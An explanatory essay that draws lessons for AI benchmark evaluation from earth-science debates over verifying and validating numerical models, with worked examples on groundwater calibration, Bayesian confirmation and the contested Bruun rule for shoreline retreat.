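# What earth-science critiques of unvalidated quantitative models teach AI evaluation

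## What does it mean to validate a model or a test?

Validating a model or a test means showing that it is good enough for a stated use. Earth scientists have argued since the 1990s about how far this is possible. By then governments had begun to base public decisions on computer models of oil reserves, groundwater and the climate, and the law could require regulators to show that such models were trustworthy. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. They added, in a single sentence, that the same was no doubt true of many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

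Companies and government offices that test AI systems face a similar difficulty. A test can give the same result every time and agree with other tests, yet still be a poor guide to what the system does once people use it. Comparing the two cases requires some definitions, because the fields use several of the same words with different meanings.

### Numerical models and calibration

A numerical model is a set of equations that represents a natural system, such as a beach or an aquifer, which is called the model's target. Most models run on computers because their equations are too complex to solve exactly. A few can be worked by hand, such as the Bruun rule, which estimates how far a beach retreats as the sea rises.

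Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, separate what a model calculates from what the modeller has to supply. The model's output is the values of its variables, such as the water level in a well. The modeller supplies the parameters, which describe characteristics of the place or process, such as how easily water passes through the rock. The modeller also sets the initial conditions (the state of the system when the run begins) and the boundary conditions (what happens at the system's edges).

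A cup of cooling coffee has all of these parts. In the usual equation, the gap between the coffee's temperature and the room's shrinks by the same fraction every minute:

$$T(t) = T_{room} + (T_0 - T_{room})\,e^{-kt}$$

The variable is $T(t)$, the temperature after $t$ minutes. The starting temperature $T_0$ is the initial condition, and the room's temperature is the boundary condition. The parameter $k$ describes how fast this cup loses heat, and no one knows it in advance. To find it, someone pours coffee at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C, waits ten minutes and reads 62 °C on a thermometer. Setting $k$ to about 0.051 makes the equation match that reading. This adjustment is called calibration, or tuning. With $k$ fixed, the model predicts about 45 °C at twenty minutes.

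The modeller chose $k$ to match the reading at ten minutes, so that match is not evidence that the model is good. The reading at twenty minutes tests the model because it could differ from the prediction.

Earth scientists calibrate for the same reason, but with many more unknowns. As Bokulich and Oreskes describe it, a model's first output often fits the observations poorly, so modellers adjust the parameters until they consider the fit acceptable. An adjusted parameter may no longer describe the quantity it is named after. In river models, "bed roughness" should reflect the size of the grains on the river bed, but where a tributary joins, modellers commonly raise it far above what the grains would suggest, because in a simplified model it also has to account for turbulence. Different parameter settings can also produce the same output, a problem modellers call non-uniqueness.

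### AI evaluations, from task to claim

An AI system is a trained AI model together with the tools and instructions it runs with. In an AI evaluation, someone runs the system on a set of tasks, scores the results by a rule and draws a conclusion from the score. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that many evaluators share.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the well-known benchmark GSM8K in this way. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the scoring rule counts an answer as right if it exactly matches the stored one. The claim is whatever someone then says about the system's reasoning.

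Benchmarks for coding are closer to paid work. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and announcements of new systems came to include its scores as standard, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 the company recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a successor whose tasks come from past feature changes in existing code repositories. The AI system has to write the feature so that new tests pass and nothing that worked before breaks. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading systems on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

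Such a figure also depends on how the evaluators ran the system. They choose which tasks to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the system and how to score its output. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls these choices the protocol. Evaluators who use a prompt that suits a system badly learn little about what that system could do with a better one. The guide deals mainly with capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do, and leaves aside propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way.

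Suppose an AI system solves 70% of the 731 tasks, or about 512, and someone concludes that it can do a software engineer's job. The score is only a count of solved tasks. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) would call it a criterion, something an evaluator can observe directly.

Reaching the conclusion from that count takes several inferences. One is from these tasks to others of the same kind. If the 731 were a random sample of all such tasks, the 70% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But benchmark makers rarely sample at random. In a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

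A further step leads from tasks to an ability, such as skill in software engineering. Researchers call such an ability a construct, an abstract quantity that nobody can observe directly. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman write that claims often don't match what a benchmark measured. For instance, a claim may be about "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

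Going from the ability to the job takes another step, because the job also includes working out what to build and dealing with customers who change their minds. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported claim about an ability is not enough to extend a benchmark result to practice. Each of these steps needs an auxiliary assumption, a premise that the score does not supply. One such assumption here is that a colleague would accept code that passes the tests.

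### Verification, validation and confirmation

Oreskes and colleagues defined verifying a model as showing that it is true. Validity is weaker, since a valid argument is one with no obvious errors of logic, and by analogy a valid model is internally consistent and has no detected flaws. They thought the word "valid" might suit computer code but would mislead if applied to a model's results for a real site. They used "confirmation" for the support a model gains when its predictions match observations, which grows with the number and variety of matches but is never complete. Official usage was much stronger. They noted that the US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

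Engineers usually mean something more modest by "verification" and "validation". *Verification, Calibration and Validation*, a teaching text from TU Delft, defines verification as checking that the code correctly carries out the intended design, and validation as checking that the model is the right one for the question at hand. *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the same distinction to AI. A supplier seeks verification that its system meets the client's specifications, and the client validates that the system meets its business needs. Only validation requires knowing who will use the system and for what.

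Some scientists who model nature side with the engineers. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that ecologists variously described validation as essential and as impossible. He proposed that a model is validated if it is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. The modeller has to state the purpose, criteria and context before the test, and validate the model again if the context changes. The purpose matters because a model calibrated to predict peak runoff may be useless for predicting total runoff, as Bokulich and Oreskes point out.

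In machine learning, "validation" often refers to a stage of development. Developers commonly divide their data into three parts: one to train the system, a validation set to compare versions and adjust settings, and a test set to use at the end. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act, follows this usage. It defines "validation data" as data used to evaluate a trained system and to tune the settings that training does not adjust, and "testing data" as data used for an independent evaluation before the system is sold or put into service. An earth scientist would call that tuning "calibration". A good score on a validation set is therefore partly like the coffee reading at ten minutes, since the developers used those data to shape the system.

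Hydrologists have had the same trouble with the word "verification". Some split their records in two, fitted the model to the first part and called the comparison with the second part "verification". Oreskes and colleagues objected that the model usually fits the second part poorly and that modellers then adjust the parameters again, so the second comparison becomes part of the calibration.

"Calibration" also has a second meaning. In a draft specification from ISO/IEC (2025), two international standards bodies, a calibration measure compares a machine-learning model's confidence with how often it is right. A model that is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence is well calibrated in this sense, whether or not anyone has tuned it. "Confirmation" also varies in meaning. It is always partial in the 1994 paper, but the ISO 9000 quality standard, which NIST quotes in its guidance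 on AI risk, treats it as complete when it defines validation as "confirmation", through objective evidence, that the requirements for an intended use have been met.

NIST acknowledged in its 2025 outline that people use some key terms inconsistently even within AI. When it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in 2026, it was still inviting comments on how to define them. Until the fields agree, it is safest to give each word one meaning. From here on, validation means showing that a model or test is good enough for a stated use, as Rykiel proposed. Confirmation means partial support from successful predictions, and calibration means tuning. Verification means showing that a model is true, except when the subject is computer code.

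### Reliability, validity and grounding

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too low is reliable, because it gives the same person the same reading each time, but it is not a valid measure of body weight, because the reading is wrong. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) takes the same distinction from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. It calls an evaluation reliable if its measures are replicable and consistent, and valid if it properly measures the ability in question.

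A 20 kg weight from a gym will reveal the fault, because the scale shows 17 kg. Stepping on the scale a sixth time will not reveal it, and a second scale from the same faulty batch will not either, because it also reads 67 kg.

How much the fault matters depends on what the scale is used for. Someone who only wants to know whether a diet is working can rely on this scale, because the 3 kg error cancels when they subtract one reading from another. A traveller with a 25 kg suitcase will read 22 kg, assume it is under the 23 kg limit, and be charged for excess weight at the airport.

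Now suppose nobody has tried the gym weight. The scale's readings agree with one another and with the second scale, but nobody has compared them with anything of known weight. The scale is then internally consistent but ungrounded. A model or test is grounded when someone has checked it against observations of its target that played no part in building it. An ungrounded scale may be perfectly accurate, but its owner can't tell until someone checks it. Similarly, an AI evaluation is internally consistent but ungrounded when repeated runs agree and other benchmarks rank the same systems in the same order, but nobody has compared the scores with what the systems do in use.

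An ability has no equivalent of the gym weight used to check a scale. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks indirectly measure abstract constructs, which have no definite metric. Psychologists had already met this problem in testing traits such as personality. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out an approach to it based on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency its makers say it measures.

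Bean and colleagues list several forms of evidence for construct validity. The tasks should cover every important aspect of the ability being tested. Scores should predict later performance, and they should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not with scores on tests of unrelated ones. Agreement between tests is therefore some evidence of validity, though two tests can share the same fault. Of the 445 benchmark papers in the review, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.

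External validity is the separate question of whether results from test conditions hold in real-world conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity. Bokulich and Oreskes use the same term for laboratory models of rivers, where the tank walls can produce effects that no real river has.

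Earth scientists have argued for more than thirty years over what a regulator, or anyone else, can conclude from a numerical model that fits past data when few independent observations of the target exist. In some cases, they have been able to compare old predictions with what happened later. The same question arises when an AI system scores well on a test and there are few independent observations of what the test is meant to measure. We still need to ask which of the earth scientists' lessons hold for evaluations of what AI systems can do and how safe they are.

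## Why did Oreskes and her colleagues say that models of nature cannot be verified?

Oreskes and her colleagues based their argument more on logic than on hydrology. Naomi Oreskes then worked in both the earth science and history departments at Dartmouth College, Kenneth Belitz was an earth scientist there, and Kristin Shrader-Frechette was a philosopher at the University of South Florida. They argued that people can verify a statement only if it describes a closed system, one in which nothing outside the description can affect the result.

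In their example, someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false. It described a real intention, but she could not have listed everything that might take her out of the house.

Arithmetic is closed, because 2 + 2 = 4 follows from what the symbols mean. Parts of a numerical model are closed in the same way, so a programmer may be able to prove that an algorithm is correct. Outside mathematics, closed systems are hard to find. Even in a card game, where everyone knows which cards are in the deck, the odds also depend on an honest dealer, as Oreskes points out in her later essay *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*.

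### What a numerical model leaves out

A groundwater model needs a value for the rock's hydraulic conductivity (how easily water passes through it) at every point. Modellers divide the ground into blocks that may be metres or kilometres across, but they usually measure conductivity in much smaller volumes, and nobody knows exactly how those measurements relate to the conductivity of a whole block. More drilling helps only up to a point, because closely spaced boreholes can change how the water moves. Oreskes and colleagues remarked that perfect knowledge of the rock would require mining it out.

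Observations also depend on assumptions. Geochemists often assume that the minerals in a rock have reached chemical equilibrium with the water around them, because they lack data on how fast the reactions run. Many rocks show signs of not having reached equilibrium.

Modellers may also leave out a process that turns out to matter, which has the same effect as setting its value to zero. Before scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, assessments of the ozone layer left out reactions that involve more than one phase of matter, such as a gas reacting on the surface of an ice particle. Chemists understood these reactions poorly and thought them unimportant. As Bokulich and Oreskes recount, the models drastically underpredicted how fast the ozone would disappear.

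Adding what a model leaves out can make its predictions less certain, because each new parameter needs a value and the modeller has to work out how it interacts with the others. Oreskes cites a 1973 analysis by O'Neill of models that track radioactive material through ecosystems. As the number of variables grew, the bias from any one of them shrank, but the measurement errors accumulated and the predictions became less certain. Oreskes calls this the complexity paradox, in which making a model more realistic also makes it harder to tell whether it is right.

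### What a failed or successful test shows

A scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions to get a prediction out of a model, and if the prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong. When Copernicus proposed in the sixteenth century that the earth moves around the sun, astronomers realised that the stars should seem to shift position between winter and summer. They looked for the shift, found none, and many rejected the theory. But they had assumed that the stars were fairly close, and the stars are actually too far away for the instruments of the time to have detected the shift.

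The observations can be wrong too. Rykiel mentions a team that spent two months re-analysing a model before discovering they had misinterpreted the data. The geochemist Nordstrom (2012) adds that a sound idea may fail because of a mistake in the calculation, or because the criterion for a good match is stricter than the model's known uncertainties allow.

According to Oreskes and colleagues, a successful prediction causes more trouble. If you found the speaker at home working on her paper and concluded that it was raining, you would be committing the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because she may have decided to work despite good weather. In the same way, a match with the data does not prove that a model is true, even though a true model would match.

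Oreskes's favourite example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of the universe. It predicted the planets' positions more accurately than Copernicus's system did, and kept that advantage until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits decades later. Astronomers who judged the two systems by their predictions therefore had good reason to prefer Ptolemy's, even though it was wrong.

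A wrong model can also match the data because two of its errors cancel out, and the modeller often has no way of knowing this.

### Two aquifers with the same water table

Groundwater offers a simple case of such errors. Imagine an aquifer that stretches 1,000 metres from a ridge to a river. Rain soaks in evenly along the way, and all the groundwater flows towards the river. The water table is highest under the ridge, and its height above the river at a distance $x$ from the ridge is

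$$h(x) = \frac{R}{2T}\,(L^2 - x^2)$$

Here $L$ is the distance from ridge to river, and $R$ is the recharge, the amount of water that reaches the water table each year. $T$ is the transmissivity, a measure of how easily the aquifer carries water, and equals the conductivity multiplied by the aquifer's thickness. More recharge raises the water table and higher transmissivity lowers it, and the height depends on these two quantities only through their ratio, $R/T$.

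The speed of the water follows a different rule. All the rain that soaks in uphill of a point has to flow past that point, through the pores in the rock. The speed is therefore

$$v(x) = \frac{R\,x}{n\,b}$$

where $n$ is the porosity (the share of the rock that consists of pores) and $b$ is the thickness. If the recharge doubles, the water moves twice as fast.

Suppose a tank halfway down the slope starts to leak a pollutant that travels with the water. The table compares two aquifers that are both 20 metres thick with a porosity of 0.3. Aquifer B gets twice as much recharge, and its rock is twice as permeable.

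| | Aquifer A | Aquifer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 200 mm a year | 400 mm a year |
| Transmissivity | 20,000 m² a year | 40,000 m² a year |
| Water table above the river, at the ridge | 5.00 m | 5.00 m |
| Water table above the river, halfway down | 3.75 m | 3.75 m |
| Time for the pollutant to reach the river | 20.8 years | 10.4 years |

A modeller who has only water levels cannot tell whether the real aquifer is A or B. If the regulator assumes A and schedules the clean-up for year 15, but the aquifer is B, the pollutant will have been in the river for more than four years by the time the clean-up starts. Extra wells would not have helped, because they would show the same levels in both cases.

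Erdal and Cirpka (2016), in *Joint inference of groundwater-recharge and hydraulic-conductivity fields from head data*, showed mathematically that the problem also affects aquifers whose properties vary from place to place. In their example, they removed a square block of rock 100 times less permeable than its surroundings and changed the pattern of recharge to compensate. The water levels stayed the same everywhere, but the flow speeds became quite different. Even a modeller who knew the water level at every point could therefore not separate recharge from conductivity without further information.

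Modellers still run into this problem. In *Request for Assistance with PEST++ Identifiability and Parameter Bound Issues*, Kumar (2026) asked an online group of groundwater modellers for help with a calibration. Another member, Richard Winston, replied that with water levels alone, one can estimate at most the ratio of recharge to conductivity.

A different kind of measurement can separate them. The Groundwater Project's *Calibrating Groundwater Models* describes Locust Grove, a farming area. An early model of the area used a recharge of 457 mm a year and a conductivity of 30.5 metres a day, and it matched the water levels. Hydrologists then estimated the age of the groundwater from traces of CFC-12, a refrigerant gas that rain carries down from the air, and found the water was much older than the model implied. They lowered the recharge to 305 mm a year and the conductivity to 16.8 metres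 a day. The new version fitted the ages far better and still fitted the levels acceptably.

That calculation also needed an auxiliary assumption, a porosity of 0.3. In the simple aquifer above, raising the porosity to 0.45 would slow the water as much as cutting the recharge from 457 to 305 mm. The CFC-12 ages therefore settled the choice between high and low recharge only for someone who already trusted the porosity figure. Oreskes and colleagues meant this when they wrote that the available data always fit more than one model. Hydrologists can remove a particular ambiguity, as they did at Locust Grove, but only if they know it exists and find a relevant measurement.

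### Forced empirical adequacy

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has argued that because truth is out of reach, science should aim for theories that fit what people can observe, a quality he calls empirical adequacy. Oreskes and colleagues called a calibrated model's empirical adequacy "forced", because modellers adjust the model again whenever new data disagree with it. They asked readers to compare how it would sound, in a debate over a toxic waste site, to say that the model is "verified" or to say that it has "forced empirical adequacy".

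Oreskes later wrote, more bluntly, that if modellers can adjust the parameters freely, calibration makes a model "refutation-proof" and hides any flaw in its basic idea. Ptolemy's followers did much the same when they kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits until the system fitted the observations.

A model that fits past data well may still not fit future data. An input error whose effect is too small to notice over twenty years of records can have a large effect over a thousand years. Conditions can also change, and hydrologists who checked old groundwater forecasts had already found some that failed for this reason.

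Oreskes and her colleagues still thought models were worth building. They called the main value of models heuristic, meaning that models guide further study. A modeller can change one input at a time to see which inputs matter, a technique called sensitivity analysis. For the leaking tank, this would show that the arrival time depends on recharge and porosity, so the regulator should pay for measurements of those rather than more wells. Models can also expose discrepancies in other models, or strengthen a hypothesis that other evidence already supports.

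Oreskes and her colleagues warned that a model may confirm its builder's biases, and that scientists should be suspicious when someone asks them to validate a result chosen in advance. Nordstrom described how agencies paid consultants to validate models for nuclear waste disposal. He doubted that a consultant with a large contract would report that the task was impossible. He also suspected that the same consultants could have invalidated the models if the agencies had asked them to.

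### Benchmarks and artificial intelligence

Before using a program on a real site, modellers often run it on a problem simple enough to solve exactly and check that the two answers agree. Many called this verification. Oreskes and colleagues preferred "bench-marking", after the fixed points from which surveyors measure heights, because the term implies an accepted standard whose absolute value nobody can know. Agreement with the exact solution is a useful check on the code but provides no evidence about the site.

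AI developers use the same word for their tests, usually without that reservation. An AI system's test results don't establish how it will perform outside the test, just as the groundwater program's results don't establish how well it describes the real site.

The paper gives no argument or example for its remark about "artificial intelligence models", so the remark settles little. Oreskes and her colleagues were discussing models that represent something else. An AI system need not represent anything in that way, and people can use it and observe what it does. An AI evaluation is more like a numerical model, because evaluators use it to draw conclusions about something they haven't observed. As with the two aquifers, different explanations can fit the same result. A system might pass a mathematics test because it reasons well or because the answers were in its training data.

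In a note, Oreskes and her colleagues observed that computer scientists were having their own bitter dispute about whether anyone can verify a program. They thought both disputes came from a demand for assurance where public safety was at stake. In computer science, the danger came from programs that control missile guidance.

### Does the argument ask too much?

If verification requires a closed system, no theory about the natural world can be verified. Oreskes and her colleagues accepted this, writing that "we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind." But the argument applies equally to doubtful forecasts for a waste site and to predictions of solar eclipses, which astronomers get right to the minute. So the fact that a model can't be verified is not by itself a reason to distrust it.

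The later essay partly fills this gap. Eclipses depend on a few quantities that hardly change, such as the sizes and orbits of three bodies, and they happen often enough for astronomers to learn from their mistakes. Weather is far more complicated, but the US National Weather Service was issuing 10 million forecasts a year, and meteorologists had repeatedly adjusted their models after bad ones. Oreskes points out that models of forest growth or of pollutants moving underground had never gone through this kind of trial and error. These models therefore differ from eclipse predictions in their track record, which no logical argument could have revealed.

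Rykiel objected that critics treated "validation" as a claim to certainty, when modellers needed only a sufficient degree of belief. He also saw no benefit in switching to "confirmation", since the dictionary lists "confirm", "validate" and "verify" as synonyms. A validated model, in his sense, need not be the best one available. He agreed that a model can match the data without having the right mechanism, and cited the ecologist Hal Caswell, who had concluded in 1976 that the same model could be validated as a predictor and refuted as a theory.

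The two aquifers illustrate Rykiel's approach. Suppose the real aquifer is B, and a town wants to know whether the water table will stay below its cellars. A model based on A gives the right levels, so it meets the requirement even though its recharge and transmissivity are both wrong by half. If the town then installs a large pump, the model will predict the wrong levels, because the drop in water level around a pump depends on transmissivity alone. The pump is a change of context, so Rykiel's rule about such changes applies.

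His approach works less well when the intended use lies in the future. Nobody can test a model today under the conditions of fifty years from now, and revalidating it later helps little if the decision cannot be undone. Bokulich and Oreskes responded that many "validated" models have failed even at their intended use. Oreskes and colleagues had also asked who decides what counts as acceptable. If a model is acceptable because it complies with a regulation, its usefulness is limited by how sound that regulation is.

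Rykiel is right that modellers can give "validation" a modest, testable meaning, and the 1994 paper has no argument against that. Oreskes and her colleagues worried that a regulator or the public would take the word to mean something stronger. Some modellers accepted their conclusion and carried on with their work. In *All Models Are Wrong*, Sterman rejects the idea that validation can establish a model's truth, and recommends many different tests of whether the model is useful. In his experience, models usually fail because nobody asked whether they suited the purpose or because their assumptions stayed hidden from the client, and rarely because they fitted historical data too loosely.

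### How much is a match worth?

Affirming the consequent is a fallacy only if the conclusion is supposed to be certain. A match between a model's predictions and observations can make the model more probable, which is what Oreskes and colleagues meant by confirmation. The match raises the probability less if a wrong model could easily have produced it too.

Suppose a modeller has a favoured account of a site and one serious rival, both with adjustable parameters, and thinks them equally likely. If the favoured account were true, it would fit the past data 90% of the time after tuning. If the rival were true, the favoured account could still be tuned to fit 60% of the time. Across 200 such sites, with each account true at 100, the favoured account would fit at 90 of the sites where it is true and 60 of those where it is false. It is therefore true at 90 of the 150 sites where it fits, so a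 fit raises the modeller's confidence in it only from 50% to 60%.

A blind test is harder to pass by luck or tuning, because the modeller submits the prediction before seeing the outcome. Suppose the favoured account would pass 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if the rival were true. Across the 200 sites, it would pass at 90 of the 100 where it is true and 10 of the 100 where it is false, so a pass raises the modeller's confidence in it from 50% to 90%. Rykiel also regarded a prediction made before anyone collects the data as the strongest case.

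The general rule multiplies the odds before the test by a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

$F$ is the favoured account, $G$ is the rival and $E$ is the result of the test. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for the tuned fit and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the blind test. For aquifers A and B, the ratio for any water level is exactly 1, so even a thousand wells with matching water levels would not change the odds.

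This also explains why Oreskes and her colleagues wanted matches to be varied as well as numerous. If a wrong model matches the data from one well, it will probably match the data from the well next door, so the second match adds little evidence. Passing three independent blind tests would raise the odds from even to 729 to 1, which is still not proof, though people reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

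The calculation depends on an estimate of how often the favoured account would pass if it were wrong, and an optimistic modeller may put that figure too low. It also compares only accounts that somebody has thought of. Before 1985, a modeller could have worked out the odds between several models of the ozone layer that all left out the reactions that mattered.

### Oreskes after 1994

The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the paper the same year in a white paper on exposure assessments (EPA 1994). The agency acknowledged that no definitive procedure for model validation had emerged, then set out its own procedures, based on peer review and statistical measures. A later report from the National Academies Press called the paper's argument persuasive and adopted the word "evaluation", which Oreskes had proposed in the meantime.

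In *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, a paper on models of lead in the environment, Oreskes (1998) argued that nobody can show that a model of a complex natural system predicts reliably before people have used it. Scientists did not fully understand how the body processes lead, and they could hardly measure how much of it a particular child swallows. Modellers used measurements taken at a single time to represent years of exposure, and they assumed that the system would stay stable.

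She did not expect a new word to remove these uncertainties, but she complained that "calling a model validated does not make it valid." She wrote that if Ptolemy's system had run on a computer, its users would have had every right to call it validated.

In the essay on the role of models, Oreskes went further and advised scientists to avoid precise long-range forecasts. She valued short-term predictions because scientists can compare them with what happens and learn from the result. A forecast for ten thousand years ahead might influence policy, but it can't improve anyone's understanding because nobody will be there to check it.

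Oreskes's main example of a forecast that misled people covered only a few weeks. In spring 1997 the National Weather Service issued two flood outlooks for the Red River at Grand Forks, North Dakota. One gave a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and the other gave 49 feet if some did. Residents prepared for up to 51 feet. The river reached 54.11 feet and caused between one and two billion dollars of damage. The Weather Service had warned that the figures were uncertain, but local officials treated them as facts, and some took 49 feet to be the maximum. Oreskes thought scientists should instead offer "what if" scenarios that set out the likely consequences of different choices. But the outlooks were already scenarios of a kind, since each rested on a stated assumption about the weather. The town's experience suggests that a scenario can also mislead people if it comes with a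 single precise number.

About twenty years after the *Science* paper, when Oreskes had become a prominent defender of climate science, an interviewer asked her in Scientific American's *Merchants of Doubt Author Slams "Corrosive" Climate Change Skepticism* whether she still had the same concerns about models. She said that she did, and that their main value was still heuristic. If the case for human-caused climate change rested only on models, she said, she would be a sceptic too. But she thought that models could form part of a persuasive case when other kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion.

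## What went wrong with the Bruun rule, and why is it still used?

Much of Oreskes's criticism concerned complicated models with many adjustable parameters. The Bruun rule has only four inputs, yet after decades of argument coastal scientists still disagree about whether observations support it.

### From a beach profile to a formula

The coastal engineer Per Bruun proposed the rule in 1954. He assumed that waves give a sandy beach a characteristic profile, steep near the shore and flatter further out. Storms disturb the profile, but averaged over many years it keeps about the same shape. Bruun reasoned that if the sea rises slowly and the waves don't change, the whole profile should move upwards and inland.

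The seabed then has to rise as much as the water does, and that takes sand. Bruun assumed that the sand comes from the upper beach and the dunes behind it, and that no other sand enters or leaves. The shoreline therefore retreats until the upper beach has supplied enough sand to raise the seabed by that amount.

Coastal Wiki's *Bruun rule for shoreface adaptation to sea-level rise*, an article mainly by Job Dronkers, derives the formula from this balance. If the sea rises by $S$ and the moving part of the profile is $L$ metres wide, raising the seabed takes $S \times L$ cubic metres of sand for each metre of coast. A retreat of $R$ metres supplies $R \times (h + B)$ cubic metres. Here $B$ is the height of the berm (the ridge of sand at the top of the beach) above the sea. The closure depth $h$ is the depth beyond which waves move too little sand to matter, and $L$ is the distance from the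 shore to that point. Setting the two amounts equal gives

$$R = S \times \frac{L}{h + B}$$

Two analysts apply the rule to a hypothetical beach with a 2 m berm, where the sea will rise by 0.5 m. The first puts the closure depth at 8 m, which the seabed reaches 500 m offshore. Raising that strip of seabed by 0.5 m takes 250 cubic metres of sand per metre of coast, and each metre of retreat supplies 10 cubic metres, so the calculated retreat is 25 m. The second puts the closure depth at 18 m, which the seabed reaches 2,000 m offshore. Raising this wider strip takes 1,000 cubic metres and each metre of retreat supplies 20, so the calculated retreat is 50 m.

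The analysts agree about the beach and the sea, but the second one's choice of closure depth doubles the predicted retreat. They therefore disagree about whether a road 40 m behind the beach will be lost. Real analysts also have to choose a closure depth. According to Coastal Wiki, engineers have several formulas for it, and none suits every coast. Researchers who tested the rule at Niigata in Japan considered depths of both 10 m and 17.5 m.

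### The case for abandoning the rule

The coastal scientists Andrew Cooper and Orrin Pilkey argued in *Sea-level rise and shoreline retreat* (2004) that it was "time to abandon the Bruun Rule". They accepted that the rule had been an advance in 1954, but researchers had since learned much more about coasts and found that several of Bruun's assumptions were false.

They gave examples the same year in *Questioning the Rules in Coastal Erosion*, a letter to *Physics Today*. Many beaches have rock or mud under the sand offshore, so waves can't freely reshape the seabed. Bottom currents also carry sand, and the formula has no term for them. The letter called the closure depth a "sediment fence" and described as absurd the assumption that no significant amount of sand flows seaward past it.

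They also pointed out that in practice the rule depends on a single number, the slope of the seabed. On the invented beach, the first analyst uses a slope of 1 in 50 and the second a slope of 1 in 100, so their predicted retreats are 50 and 100 times the rise in sea level. Nothing else about the beach, such as a reef or a river mouth, changes the answer.

Cooper and Pilkey found coastal managers using the Bruun rule in at least 26 countries on six continents. They thought it survived partly because it is easy to apply, produces a number and has no easy alternative. They also blamed other scientists for promoting the rule or applying it uncritically, and added that people struggled to weigh its supposed proofs against its supposed disproofs. They suspected that policy makers' faith in the rule had held back research into how coasts really respond.

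### Field tests that both sides can cite

The 2004 paper listed attempts to compare the rule with known erosion rates in places such as Louisiana, Chesapeake Bay and the Great Lakes. In a passage quoted on CoastAdapt, an Australian website about adapting to coastal change, Cooper concluded that "none has demonstrated that it works."

Rosati, Dean and Walton (2013), in *The Modified Bruun Rule Extended for Landward Transport*, reviewed studies from the same places and found more mixed results. Lake Michigan rose by slightly more than a metre during a study that ran from 1967 to 1976. Its shore responded broadly as the rule predicts, and the predictions agreed well with the measurements by the last survey. In Chesapeake Bay, a 1978 study by Rosen compared the rule with about a century of erosion along 13 stretches of shore. The average prediction was within 3% of the measured erosion, which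 is good enough for estimating the total across the bay, but errors for single stretches ranged from −68% to +224%, too large to help someone who owns a house on one of them.

Two teams later measured the ratio of retreat to sea-level rise along the same five parts of the US East Coast. Leatherman and colleagues found ratios of 110 to 181, and Zhang and colleagues found 50 to 120. The ranges barely overlap, yet the first team wrote that the model "is confirmed" and the second that the rule "is validated". At Niigata, where the land was sinking because of groundwater pumping, Mimura and Nobuoka had already declared the rule "verified". Oreskes and her colleagues had tried to distinguish these three terms.

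Other results went against the rule. At 37 sites in Louisiana, List and colleagues found no good correlation between retreat and sea-level rise. Florida's east coast grew seaward by 13 cm a year for about a century before anyone began adding sand to its beaches. Rosati and colleagues judged field attempts to verify the rule "quantitatively inconclusive".

The Bruun rule is hard to test partly because sea-level rise moves a shoreline slowly, while storms, wind and currents along the coast move it a lot. According to Coastal Wiki, even long records rarely allow researchers to isolate the small part caused by sea-level rise. When a coast behaves very differently from the prediction, a defender can say the coast did not meet the rule's assumptions. Astronomers could have defended Copernicus in the same way by giving up the assumption that the stars were close.

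This defence is usually true for the Bruun rule. The rule assumes that currents along the shore bring in the same amount of sand as they take away, and most coasts don't meet that condition. That protects the rule from refutation, but it also means the rule applies to few beaches.

Experimenters can meet the rule's assumptions in a wave tank by keeping sand from entering or leaving and holding the waves constant for as long as necessary. Coastal Wiki reports reasonable agreement with the rule in such experiments if the profile has time to settle. The tank is close to the closed system that Oreskes and her colleagues described, so good results there are only weak evidence that the rule works on an open coast.

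Seenath and Dale (2024), in *On the Bruun Rule suitability for modelling shoreline change*, applied the rule to a 12.5 km beach on Long Beach Barrier Island, New York, where the sea rose 0.2 m between 1966 and 2016. With their inputs, the rule gives a retreat of 11 to 18 m, depending on the location, but about two thirds of the shoreline advanced.

They measured accuracy with a score that is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that is only as accurate as assuming the shoreline doesn't move. The rule scored −13, so its squared errors added up to 14 times those from assuming no change. MIKE21, a computer model that simulates waves and currents, scored 0.2.

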